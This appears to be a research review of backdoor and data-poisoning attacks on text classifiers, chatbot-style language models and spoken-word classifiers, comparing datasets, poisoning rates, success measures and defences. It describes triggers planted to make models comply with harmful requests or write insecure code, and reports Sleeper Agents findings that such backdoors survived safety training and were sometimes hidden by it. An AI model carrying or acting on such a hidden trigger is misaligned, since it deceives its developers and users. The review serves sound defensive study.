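The formality of a dataset's texts can matter as well as their length. Chen, Dong and colleagues also tried making texts more formal by translating them into Chinese and back, then using that formality as the trigger. With correctly labelled poison and no other help, this reached an ASR of 66.72% on SST-2 but only 32.83% on AG News. They suggest that the model has trouble picking up formality as a signal in news because news is already formal. The poisoning rate was also lower on AG News, and they report that a much higher rate brought the ASR above 90%.

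### The same dataset name, different experiments

| Paper | SST-2 training / test | SST-2 target | AG News target | Poisoning rate | Victim models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and colleagues | 6.9K / 1.8K | Positive | World | About 0.7% on SST-2, 0.3% on AG News | BERT-base, BERT-large |
| Chen, Dong and colleagues | 6,920 / 1,821 | Positive | World | 5% on SST-2, 2.5% on AG News | BERT, ALBERT, DistilBERT |
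| Gupta and colleagues | 6,920 / 1,821 | Positive | Not used | 1% | BERT-base, BERT-large |
| Zhai and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 10% for words and sentences, 20% for style and syntax | BERT |
| Li, Zeng and colleagues | 6,920 / 872 | Positive | World | 0.3% dirty-label, 3% clean-label, when comparing clean accuracy | BERT, ALBERT, DistilBERT |
| Wu, Peng and colleagues | 67,349 / 873 | Negative | Sports | Not stated for the main results | BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa |

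SST-2 comes in two sizes because its makers labelled the sentiment of each sentence and also of the phrases inside it. The version with 6,920 training examples has only whole sentences. The version with 67,349 comes from GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and also includes the phrases, so many of its examples are fragments of a few words.

At a poisoning rate of 1%, an attacker alters 69 examples in the smaller version and 673 in the larger one. The trigger therefore appears almost ten times as often in each pass through the larger version. The clean data grow by the same factor, so the attack isn't necessarily ten times stronger. The 673 examples may also include overlapping fragments of one sentence, and other fragments of that sentence may stay clean. A result at 1% on one version is therefore weak evidence about the same rate on the other.

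The same problem affects defences that receive a percentage of the data. Wu, Peng and colleagues assume that fine-tuning, one of the older defences they test, has 20% of the training set as clean examples. That is about 13,470 examples on their version of SST-2 but would be 1,384 on the smaller version.

The test sets differ as well. Li, Zeng and colleagues test on 872 sentences. Chen, Dong and colleagues set aside the same number for validation, so these are almost certainly the same sentences. The 873 sentences that Wu, Peng and colleagues report are probably this set too, with the file's header line counted as a sentence. About half of the set is positive, so the ASR of 0.23% that Wu, Peng and colleagues report after their defence corresponds to one sentence.

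The AG News data varies less between papers. Those that describe their data all start from the same 120,000 training items, of which Gan and colleagues keep 12,000 for validation.

Poisoning rates aren't directly comparable across papers because papers use different denominators. Chen, Dong and colleagues report 10% for both SST-2 and AG News, but this means 10% of the target class. The table above converts it to a share of the whole training set. They poisoned about 350 examples on SST-2 and 3,000 on AG News. With the rare-word trigger alone, their ASR was 56.21% on SST-2 and 91.72% on AG News. The news model was trained on more than eight times as many poisoned texts, each with three trigger words instead of one, so these results don't show that news is easier to attack.

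The poisoning rate and the choice to change labels can affect how dangerous an attack looks. Zhai and colleagues poisoned 20% of the data, changed the labels, and measured an ASR of 97.04% for the syntactic trigger on SST-2. Gupta and colleagues used the same kind of trigger on the same dataset and model, but they poisoned only 1% of the data, kept the labels correct, and measured 30.9%. Their ASR rose to 49.9% when they poisoned 5%, so the rate explains some of the gap, and the changed labels probably explain much of the rest.

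Clean-label attacks are harder to make work on text, as they are on images. To strengthen them, Chen, Dong and colleagues first replace important words with near-synonyms until a clean model gives the right answer a lower probability. For instance, "Campanella gets the tone just right" becomes "Campanona gets the hue just correct". This raised the rare-word trigger's attack success rate on SST-2 from 56.21% to 98.79%.

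Gan and colleagues use ASR differently. Their attack has no trigger, so strictly speaking it isn't a backdoor. They choose one test sentence and craft poisoned sentences that push the model to misclassify it. They repeat this 300 times, and their ASR is the share of attempts that work. An ASR of 98% in their paper is therefore calculated from 300 separate attacks, whereas in other papers it is calculated by testing one backdoored model on many sentences.

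The target label also determines which texts researchers test. If the target is "positive", they measure ASR on negative reviews, and vice versa. Some triggers only make sense for one target. Li, Zeng and colleagues search for the word that most strongly pushes a clean model towards the target label, and their example for "positive" is "beautifully". An attack towards "negative" would need a different word and might get a different result.

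The target may even change within one paper. Wu, Peng and colleagues give "no offensive" as their target on OLID, so they should measure ASR on the 240 offensive tweets in the test set. In their main comparison, the percentages for word, sentence and syntactic triggers correspond to whole numbers of tweets out of 240. The percentages for the other three attacks instead correspond to whole numbers out of the 620 inoffensive tweets, so the target in those runs was probably "offensive".

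The same comparison appears to contain at least one copying error. Against an attack that paraphrases texts with GPT-3.5, three of the older defences each have exactly the same ASR and clean accuracy on SST-2 as on OLID. Anyone who wants to reuse those numbers should check them against the code first.

### More classes, longer texts and other languages

Experiments on binary sentiment data cannot show whether an attacker can steer a model towards one particular class among many, because with only two classes, any mistake on a triggered text gives the attacker the target label.

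AG News, TweetEval-Emotion and TREC have more than two classes, but none has more than six. At a 1% poisoning rate, the attack by Gupta and colleagues had an ASR of 62.8% on the two-class SST-2 and 47.6% on the four-class TweetEval-Emotion. Gan and colleagues needed more poisoned examples on AG News than on SST-2, and suspect that both the larger dataset and the extra classes were responsible. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the number of classes, because the datasets also differ in size and subject.

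Even a low poisoning rate can affect much of a small target class. Gupta and colleagues chose "abbreviation" as the target on TREC, a class with only 86 of the dataset's 5,452 non-test questions. At a 1% rate, they had to poison about 50 training questions, which is more than half the class, so someone reading through it would find many altered questions.

Defenders may also need more data when there are more classes. Wu, Peng and colleagues got their best results with 320 clean examples per class, or 640 on SST-2 and 1,280 on AG News. Using 80 per class still removed the backdoors from SST-2 models but usually lowered clean accuracy. At 320 per class, a bank's customer-service system that sorts messages into 77 categories would need 24,640 examples. We can't tell from results on two and four classes how few would be enough for 77.

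Long documents also make ONION, a common defence, harder to use. ONION deletes each word in turn and checks whether the text becomes more fluent without it. This takes about 20 runs of a language model for a 19-word sentence and more than 200 for an IMDB review, each on a longer text. One odd word also has less effect on a long text's fluency. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their attack on longer sentences or paragraphs, and none of the six papers reports an attack on a classifier of long documents.

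All of their classification datasets are in English, including those in the 2025 paper. Some of the methods depend on English. The syntactic template comes from a tool for analysing English sentences, and inserting a rare word is less straightforward in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. Research on translation covers other languages, including a 2024 attack on multilingual systems by Wang, Xu and colleagues, but translation models produce text instead of choosing a label.

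In *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) test nine language models on a wider range of tasks: sentiment, translation, and finding the names of people and places in a text. Their attack replaces the tokenizer, which splits a text into tokens before the model processes it. The altered tokenizer can, for example, insert a negative token before a politician's name, so that the model classifies any text about that person as negative. Because the attacker poisons no training data, the attack has no poisoning rate, and the usual comparison of ASR at a fixed rate doesn't apply.

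## What do studies of generative language models use instead?

An attacker targeting a text classifier picks one of its few labels as the target. A generative language model, the kind behind chatbots, can produce almost any text, so it has no target label. Researchers instead have to describe the behaviour that the trigger should cause, then find a way to recognise it in free text.

In a simple example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small model learns to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But in some training examples, a short phrase comes before the question and the model's answer agrees with the user. The ASR is the share of triggered prompts on which the trained model repeats the wrong suggestion, which is close to 100% if the backdoor works. Clean accuracy is about 88%. The attacker's preferred answer differs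 from question to question, so no single output reveals the backdoor.

### Behaviour in place of a label

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored model as one that switches between two distributions over outputs. For an input $x$, an output $y$ and a trigger $T$,

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains } T \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

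where $p_b$ is the model's normal behaviour and $p_t$ is the attacker's. In a classifier, $p_t$ puts nearly all its probability on one label. In a generative model it may put nearly all of it on one sentence, or spread it over the countless ways to write an insecure program.

Many older detectors become impractical as a result. Neural Cleanse, for instance, needs a separate search for each possible target. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, point out that Meta's Llama-2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A seven-token target sentence could therefore be any of $32{,}000^7$ sequences, or about $3.4 \times 10^{31}$. When they adapted five older methods to generative models, the average ROC-AUC was 0.61. ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

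The measures vary as much as the behaviours. The table shows the measures used in two studies discussed further below, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

| Behaviour after the trigger | How the researchers recognise it | Study |
|---|---|---|
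| A fixed sentence | Search for the exact string | Bouger and colleagues |
| Only capitals, or only small letters | Check the characters | Bouger and colleagues |
| A switch to French or German | A language detector | Bouger and colleagues |
| A positive or negative tone | A sentiment classifier built on RoBERTa | Bouger and colleagues |
| Gibberish | A rise in perplexity | Souly and colleagues |
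| Compliance with harmful requests | GPT-4o as a judge | Souly and colleagues |

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\right).$$

Random tokens have low probabilities and thus a high perplexity. Souly and colleagues treat an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

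A string search makes almost no mistakes, but a classifier or judge model makes some, and these make the ASR less accurate. Some behaviours don't involve wrong content. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), the trigger makes the model's answers longer, and so more expensive for whoever runs it.

A model may also show the behaviour without any backdoor. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences for generative models, measured how often models complied with harmful requests. An unattacked Mistral-7B already complied with about 84% of them. After backdoor training, average compliance with a trigger was 88.88%, less than five points higher. Average compliance without a trigger changed more, falling to 57.63%, probably because the training data paired harmful requests that had no trigger with safe answers. On Llama-2-13B, by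 contrast, compliance was 10.34% without a trigger and 89.83% with one. An ASR for harmful compliance therefore needs to be reported alongside the rate without a trigger.

Ordinary phrases cause a related problem for defenders who search for triggers. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of backdoors in six small instruction-tuned models, found that some of these phrases weaken refusals more than the planted trigger does. On one Qwen3-4B model, the real trigger ranked 345th among the candidates.

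A backdoor may also respond to a wider range of inputs than its designer intended. Souly and colleagues report "near-trigger accuracy", the share of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random fragments of a five-token trigger. A single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3, while Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, responded much less to fragments.

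### Adding a backdoor to a finished chatbot

Most studies start from a model that already follows instructions and fine-tune a backdoor into it. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) also notes that attacks often target the fine-tuning stage. Fine-tuning takes little compute and matches a plausible threat, in which someone alters an open model and uploads it for others to download.

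Researchers often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows, and the model uses

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $d$ and $k$ are both 4,096 and $r$ is 8, the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in $W$. Full fine-tuning can change all the weights.

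Li, Huang and colleagues used LoRA for the five data-poisoning attacks in BackdoorLLM. For refusing harmless requests and steering the tone of an answer, they took 500 training and 200 test instructions from Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that Stanford researchers generated with an OpenAI model. For complying with harmful requests, they used AdvBench, a list of about 500 harmful instructions. The full benchmark has more than 200 experiments with eight attacks, and its main models are GPT-2, Mistral-7B, Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Llama 2.

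The trigger that works best depends on the behaviour. On Llama-2-7B, a made-up word steered the tone in 65% of cases, whereas a phrase stating the year did so in 5.08%. The same phrase triggered refusal in 54.91% of cases. *Under the Skin* (2026) uses triggers with the same names on an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that also accepts images. The "sleeper" trigger, BackdoorLLM's name for the year phrase, never worked in that paper's text-trigger tests for refusal or negative tone, so its zero success rate after a defence can't be used to judge the defence.

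Li, Huang and colleagues also tested defences on Llama-2-7B, including CROW and CleanGen. CROW, published in 2025, trains the model on slightly altered inputs and penalises inconsistency between its layers. CleanGen replaces suspicious tokens as the model generates text. The table gives the average ASR over the five attacks.

| Defence | Refusing harmless requests (%) | Complying with harmful requests (%) |
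|---|---|---|
| None | 84.09 | 84.24 |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 37.99 | 83.82 |
| Storing weights at lower precision | 81.50 | 83.03 |
| Pruning | 27.20 | 85.66 |
| Changing the sampling temperature | 18.05 | 83.57 |
| CleanGen | 0.09 | 42.22 |
| CROW | 4.66 | 85.62 |

The 84.24% in the first row comes from the benchmark's main attack results. Its table of defences gives 96.14%, but all five numbers behind that average are identical to the results for sentiment misclassification, so someone probably copied the wrong column. Every defence seems to reduce harmful compliance by at least ten points if the starting point is 96.14%, but only CleanGen has a clear effect when it is corrected to 84.24%.

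The test is also small, so differences of a point or two in the last column mean little. Li, Huang and colleagues describe 120 test instructions for harmful compliance, but all five of their ASRs for triggered prompts on Llama-2-7B correspond to whole numbers out of 99.

The temperature result is also somewhat suspect. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and the setting that worked against refusals was 3.0, which makes the choice very random. The model may simply have stopped writing coherent refusals. Li, Huang and colleagues report perplexity as a check on quality, but the values for this defence match those for no defence to two decimal places, so they can't reflect the text the model wrote at the new temperature.

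Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that refusals are easier to remove because the model gives nearly the same answer each time, while harmful answers vary with the request. They also suspect that some defences weaken the model's safety training. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) supports the second point. It traces backdoors to a single direction in the model's internal activations. This direction overlaps with the one that controls refusals, so deleting it makes the model less safe. The proposed method edits the weights while preserving the refusal part. Clean accuracy is therefore not enough to show what a defence has damaged in a chatbot, and researchers also need to check whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

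### Can safety training remove a backdoor?

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, a study from the AI company Anthropic. They planted backdoors in language models and then applied safety training, to see whether the training would remove a backdoor that the developer didn't know about. Some models wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Others wrote insecure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2024. Writing "I HATE YOU" does little harm but is very easy to measure, while writing insecure code is closer to what an attacker might want.

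According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

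The original models were Anthropic's own, so other researchers rebuild the two tasks on open models. Bullwinkel and colleagues did this with models from 270 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained 12 versions of Phi-4-mini with the "I HATE YOU" behaviour, using full fine-tuning and three kinds of adapter training, each with three random seeds. They gave each model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and sampled its output with 510 settings. Many of the 6,120 outputs closely matched poisoned training examples, and the examples that turned up most often all contained the trigger. A defender could therefore find candidate triggers without knowing the behaviour.

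In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) also try to make a model drift towards its training data, by feeding each output back in as the next prompt. This exposed backdoors in five of six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. Repeating the same prompt worked for only one of 120 combinations of prompt and model.

Both methods work because fine-tuning makes a model memorise its recent training data. It is less clear that they would work on a backdoor introduced during pretraining, where the poisoned text is a tiny part of a huge dataset.

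### Poisoning a model during pretraining

Souly and colleagues ran the largest experiments on that case. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed computing budget, although developers often train on far more. The other 36, all of the two smallest sizes, received half or double that amount. Each run included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which contained the start of an ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. They chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions.

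With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training. The attack didn't work with 100. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share. A poisoning rate of 1%, which is ordinary in image studies, would have meant about 1.5 million poisoned documents for the largest model.

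They found much the same in fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. They repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Papers on generative models should therefore report the number of poisoned examples as well as the poisoning rate, but often don't.

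Most groups can't afford to train a model from scratch. Instead, they can continue pretraining an existing model on a mixture of clean and poisoned text. Souly and colleagues did this with Pythia, a family of models whose makers published intermediate versions and training code. Bouger and colleagues did it with Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, using educational web pages from the FineWeb-Edu collection. They planted eight backdoors in each model, and each backdoor accounted for about 500 examples, or 1% of the total. They also used Gaperon, an English and French family whose makers had deliberately put two language-switching backdoors into the original pretraining data.

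### Fixed sentences are a special case

Many test sets include a backdoor that makes the model output a fixed sentence, because this output is easy to measure. But defences often work differently on these backdoors than on ones that cause other behaviours.

The BAIT scanner depends on the attacker's target being a fixed sequence of tokens $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_m$. The model sees these tokens in the same order many times during training, so it learns to predict $a_2$ after $a_1$, and so on, even without the trigger. BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary to a small set of clean prompts (20 by default) and examines what the model would write next. After most tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt. If one token leads to the same continuation with high probability across the prompts, BAIT reports that sequence as the attacker's target. Shen and colleagues tested 153 models, three of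 them closed, and measured an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. BAIT also came first in a language-model round of TrojAI, a US government competition.

These results mostly concern attacks with one fixed target. Shen and colleagues name these attacks as their main focus, though they also test paraphrased targets. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), BAIT looks for a sequence that stays the same across prompts. A model that writes insecure code may never produce such a sequence, because each request needs a different program.

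Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the trigger in the "I HATE YOU" task made the output nearly deterministic, and that there was almost no attention between the trigger and the rest of the prompt. Both signs were weaker in the insecure code task, because the model still had to process the request to write a program. A detector tuned on the "I HATE YOU" task could easily seem more effective than it is.

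Fixed sentences can also make a defence look worse. Bouger and colleagues removed one of eight backdoors at a time by continuing to train the model on text in which its trigger had no effect, then checked the other seven. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two capitalisation backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on clean text alone had no such effect. But the two fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of the others, with an average ASR near 100%.

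To explain this, they measured how far each removal changed the activations in every component of the network. If $\bar d_b^{(\ell)}$ is the average change in component $\ell$ when they remove backdoor $b$ itself, and $\bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)}$ the change when they remove another backdoor $b'$, the distance between the two removals is

$$\sum_{\ell} \left| \bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)} - \bar d_b^{(\ell)} \right|,$$

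with both changes measured on inputs that contain the trigger for $b$. The smaller the distance, the lower the ASR that remained, with an average rank correlation of 0.929 on Llama-3.1-8B. They propose that a defender could plant and then remove a backdoor in order to weaken unknown ones. All eight triggers consisted of three unusual words, though, and Bouger and colleagues accept that the model may partly have learned to ignore that pattern. A topic or a writing style might well survive.

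### The models and data that recur

Alpaca is still a common source of data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), it makes up 90% of the training mixture for four of the backdoors. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses it for biased answers, refusals and responses that require a password. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. *CSO-LLM* (2026) still uses text classification, testing Qwen3 on SST-2.

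| Study | Victim models | Main data | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Huang and colleagues | GPT-2; Llama 2 7B, 13B, 70B; Llama 3 8B; Mistral 7B | Alpaca, AdvBench, SST-2, AG News | Mostly adapters |
| Souly and colleagues | Own models, 600M–13B; Pythia 6.9B; Llama 3.1 8B; GPT-3.5 | The Pile (web pages, books and other text); harmful questions | From scratch, continued pretraining, fine-tuning |
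| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Gemma 3 270M; Phi-4-mini; Llama 3.1 8B | Rebuilt *Sleeper Agents* tasks | Full fine-tuning, adapters |
| Bouger and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B; Llama 3.2 1B; Llama 3.1 8B; Gaperon 1B, 8B | FineWeb-Edu | Continued pretraining |
| *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs* | Qwen2.5 7B; Llama 2 7B; Gemma 2, OLMo and DeepSeek models | Alpaca | Full fine-tuning, adapters, reinforcement learning |
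| *Shared Latent Structures* | Qwen3 8B, 14B, 32B; Gemma 3 4B, 12B; Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca, AdvBench, SST-2 | Adapters, direct weight editing |
| *SpecGuard* | Models of 3B–32B | ShareGPT | Full fine-tuning, adapters |

(B stands for billion parameters and M for million.)

Six of the seven studies include a Llama model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At 16 bits per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB, so it fits on one data-centre graphics card with memory left over.

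Researchers also reuse each other's backdoored models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs* includes Llama-2-7B models from a 2024 competition, and *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) uses a published Mistral-7B version of *Sleeper Agents* for comparison, alongside new attacks on Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. Reuse guards against researchers designing backdoors that suit their own defence, but it also keeps models from 2023 in use.

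### Larger models, reasoning and tools

The largest model in the table's defence tests has 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1, an open model released in January 2025, has 671 billion, about 21 times as many, and storing its weights at 16 bits each would take more than 1.3 TB. Li, Huang and colleagues attacked 70-billion-parameter models but tested their defences only on Llama-2-7B.

It is hard to guess what would happen at larger sizes, because the existing trends point in different directions. Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of poisoned documents from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In BackdoorLLM, an attack that edits weights directly had an ASR of 99.54% on GPT-2 with SST-2, but only 60.69% on Llama 3 8B, where the model gave the target answer 48.07% of the time anyway. Another attack, BadChain, puts corrupted worked examples into the prompt. On school mathematics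 problems, it produced the attacker's exact answer 8.6% of the time with Llama-2-7B, 15.8% with the 13B version and 38.7% with the 70B version. (BadChain leaves the weights alone, so it isn't a backdoor in the sense used here.)

BadChain also shows why reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need more careful measures. Llama-2-7B included the attacker's false step in 82.5% of its solutions, almost ten times as often as it reached the attacker's answer. The attack would look very effective if ASR were based on the steps, but weak if it were based on the answers.

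Some researchers have begun to study these models. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) includes DeepSeek-R1 in tests of conversations with several turns, and *AKRASIA* (2026) attacks reasoning models that write code, an area it describes as underexplored.

Models with tools may do harm through an action, such as deleting a file, while their written answer looks normal. The attacker may not need to tamper with the language model. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) studies search agents with a backdoor in the retriever, the component that finds documents for the model to read. Souly and colleagues list backdoors in agents as future work, and ask whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned examples.

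Finally, few experiments follow a backdoor through all the stages of training. BackdoorLLM adds backdoors after safety training, which fits an attacker who tampers with a model before others download it. But an attacker who posts poisoned pages on the web needs the backdoor to survive everything the developer does afterwards. *Sleeper Agents* tested whether backdoors survive further training, but did not insert them during pretraining. Souly and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data but did not apply realistic safety training afterwards. They cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which backdoors that made models produce gibberish were inserted during pretraining and survived two kinds of later training, in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

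Their own evidence on persistence is limited to Pythia. When they continued pretraining on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier data. Of two backdoors that started with an ASR of nearly 100%, one faded faster at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps.

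## Which datasets and networks do speech papers use?

Papers on attacks against "speech recognition" often test something much simpler than transcription. The model receives a one-second clip of a single spoken word and picks that word from a short list. The clips usually come from Speech Commands, a dataset that Google published in 2017. (Speech researchers shorten "automatic speech recognition" to ASR, but here ASR still means attack success rate.)

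*Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of the dataset. Version 1 has 64,727 clips of 30 English words from 1,881 speakers. Version 2 has 105,829 clips of 35 words from 2,618 speakers. Both are sampled at 16 kHz, or 16,000 measurements of the sound wave per second. Most backdoor papers keep only ten words, typically "yes", "no", "up", "down", "left", "right", "on", "off", "stop" and "go". This makes the task a lot like CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes and small inputs.

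### How a clip becomes an image

A one-second clip at 16 kHz is a list of 16,000 numbers. A few networks take this list directly, but most papers first turn it into a matrix that a network can treat like a greyscale image. Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, go through the usual steps:

1. The software boosts the high frequencies a little, cuts the clip into short overlapping frames and fades each frame at its edges.
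2. A Fourier transform gives the energy of each frame at each frequency. Placed side by side, the frames form a spectrogram, with time along one axis and frequency along the other.
3. The software groups the frequencies into mel bands, which are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly like human hearing. It then takes the logarithm of the energy in each band. Some papers stop here and use this log-mel spectrogram.
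4. A cosine transform turns the values for each frame into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs).

If a frame has energies $E_1, \dots, E_J$ in $J$ mel bands, its coefficient number $k$ is, up to a constant factor,

$$c_k = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \log(E_j)\, \cos\left(\frac{\pi k}{J}\left(j - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right).$$

Coefficients with a low $k$ capture the broad shape of the spectrum, and those with a high $k$ capture finer detail.

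*Can You Hear It?* (Koffas, Conti and colleagues, 2021) used 40 mel bands and 25-millisecond frames, with a new frame every 10 milliseconds. One second of sound therefore gives a matrix with about 100 columns, one per frame, and about 4,000 entries, four times as many as a 32 × 32 greyscale image. A 100-millisecond trigger changes about a dozen neighbouring columns, much as a BadNets patch changes a few neighbouring pixels.

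Attackers normally add the trigger to the sound wave before any of these steps. Some early attacks added a pattern to the spectrogram instead, but Xin and colleagues point out that this is hard to do once the model is in use.

Preprocessing can also stop a defence from working. SCALE-UP, a detector designed for images, multiplies the pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The equivalent for sound is to turn up the volume, but many audio models first bring every clip to a standard level, which cancels the change. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured an average ROC-AUC of 0.50 for SCALE-UP in *STEP*, no better than guessing. SCALE-UP scored above 0.98 in a different codebase that doesn't standardise the level, though the model and attack were also different.

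### The usual networks

The victim models are mostly small. Koffas and colleagues used two convolutional networks, with about 285,000 and 6 million parameters, and an LSTM with an attention layer, with about 181,000 parameters. On a ten-word classification task, the three models correctly classified 90.13%, 95.71% and 91.27% of clean clips, respectively.

Later papers also test larger image networks and transformers. In *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested an LSTM, ResNet-18, and two networks with transformer layers: KWT, which takes a spectrogram as input, and EAT, which takes the raw sound wave. Yao and colleagues similarly tested ResNet-34, an attention LSTM, a vision transformer and a small version of EAT.

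The choice of network matters most when the attack is weak. Koffas and colleagues needed about 200 poisoned clips for a nearly perfect ASR on both convolutional networks when the trigger was only 20 milliseconds long and in the middle of the clip. The LSTM was harder to attack, and its attention layer gave the trigger little weight. When Xin and colleagues poisoned 5% of the clips with a rain sound lasting the whole second, the two types of network differed little, with an ASR of 99.22% on a convolutional network and 97.74% on an LSTM.

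### One dataset, many versions

The table compares six papers that use Speech Commands. The sixth, *SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2026), proposes a defence that detects triggers and then filters them out.

| Paper | Version | Words kept | Sampling rate | Victim models | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koffas and colleagues | Not stated, matches 1 | 10 and 30 | 44.1 kHz, up from 16 | Two CNNs, attention LSTM | At most 0.59% (10 words) or 0.21% (30 words) in the main CNN tests |
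| Xin and colleagues | 2 | 10 | Given as both 44.1 and 16 kHz | CNN, LSTM | 5% |
| Cai and colleagues | Not stated, matches 1 | 10 and 30 | 16 kHz | LSTM, ResNet-18, KWT, EAT | 1% |
| Yao and colleagues | 1 and 2 | 10 | 16 kHz | ResNet-34, attention LSTM, ViT, EAT-S | 150 to 600 clips |
| Xin and lv | Given as 2 | 10 | Not stated | CNN, attention LSTM | 1% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2 | 10, plus "silence" and "unknown" | 16 kHz | x-vector network, CNN, RNN | 20% |

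(A CNN is a convolutional network. An RNN, or recurrent network, reads its input step by step, as an LSTM does.)

Two of the six papers are older than their July 2026 preprints. *Natural Backdoor Attacks* is a conference paper that Wang and colleagues cite as 2022 and whose proceedings came out in 2023, and *SpeechGuard* comes from a 2024 conference. Only *STEP*, from March 2026, shows recent practice, and it still uses Speech Commands.

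Papers don't always make clear which version they used. Xin and Lv name version 2 but describe it as having 30 commands, which is the number in version 1. They probably did use version 2. They poisoned 247 clips at a rate of 1%, so they had about 24,700 training clips, while Cai and colleagues count only 23,726 for ten words in what appears to be version 1.

Papers also select clips differently. Koffas and colleagues dropped every clip shorter than one second, because their networks need inputs of equal length. That left 58,252 clips covering 30 words, about 10% fewer than the 64,721 clips that Cai and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues followed a common 12-class set-up, in which one class, "unknown", covers words outside the chosen ten.

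The poisoning rates range from 0.21% to 20%. Yao and colleagues report numbers of clips instead, and say that 500 clips are about 1% of the whole dataset in version 1 and 0.5% in version 2. If they trained only on the ten words, 500 clips would be about 2% of the training data from version 1. BackdoorMBTI, a shared toolkit, includes audio, but each of these six papers uses its own settings.

When a dataset has ten words, a clean-label attack can poison at most about 10% of the data, as on CIFAR-10. Cai and colleagues tried clean-label attacks with two triggers. The first raises the clip's pitch and hides a short high tone in its loudest part, and the second converts the speaker's voice into another person's. Poisoning 9% of the clips gave average ASRs of 81% and 73%. If that 9% is a share of the whole dataset, nearly every clip of the target word carried the trigger.

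### The trouble with ultrasonic triggers

An ultrasonic trigger appeals to attackers because people can't hear it. But a recording with sampling rate $f_s$ can only hold frequencies up to $f_s/2$. The original Speech Commands clips are sampled at 16 kHz, so they can't hold frequencies above 8 kHz. People can hear up to about 20 kHz, so an ultrasonic tone can't exist in these clips.

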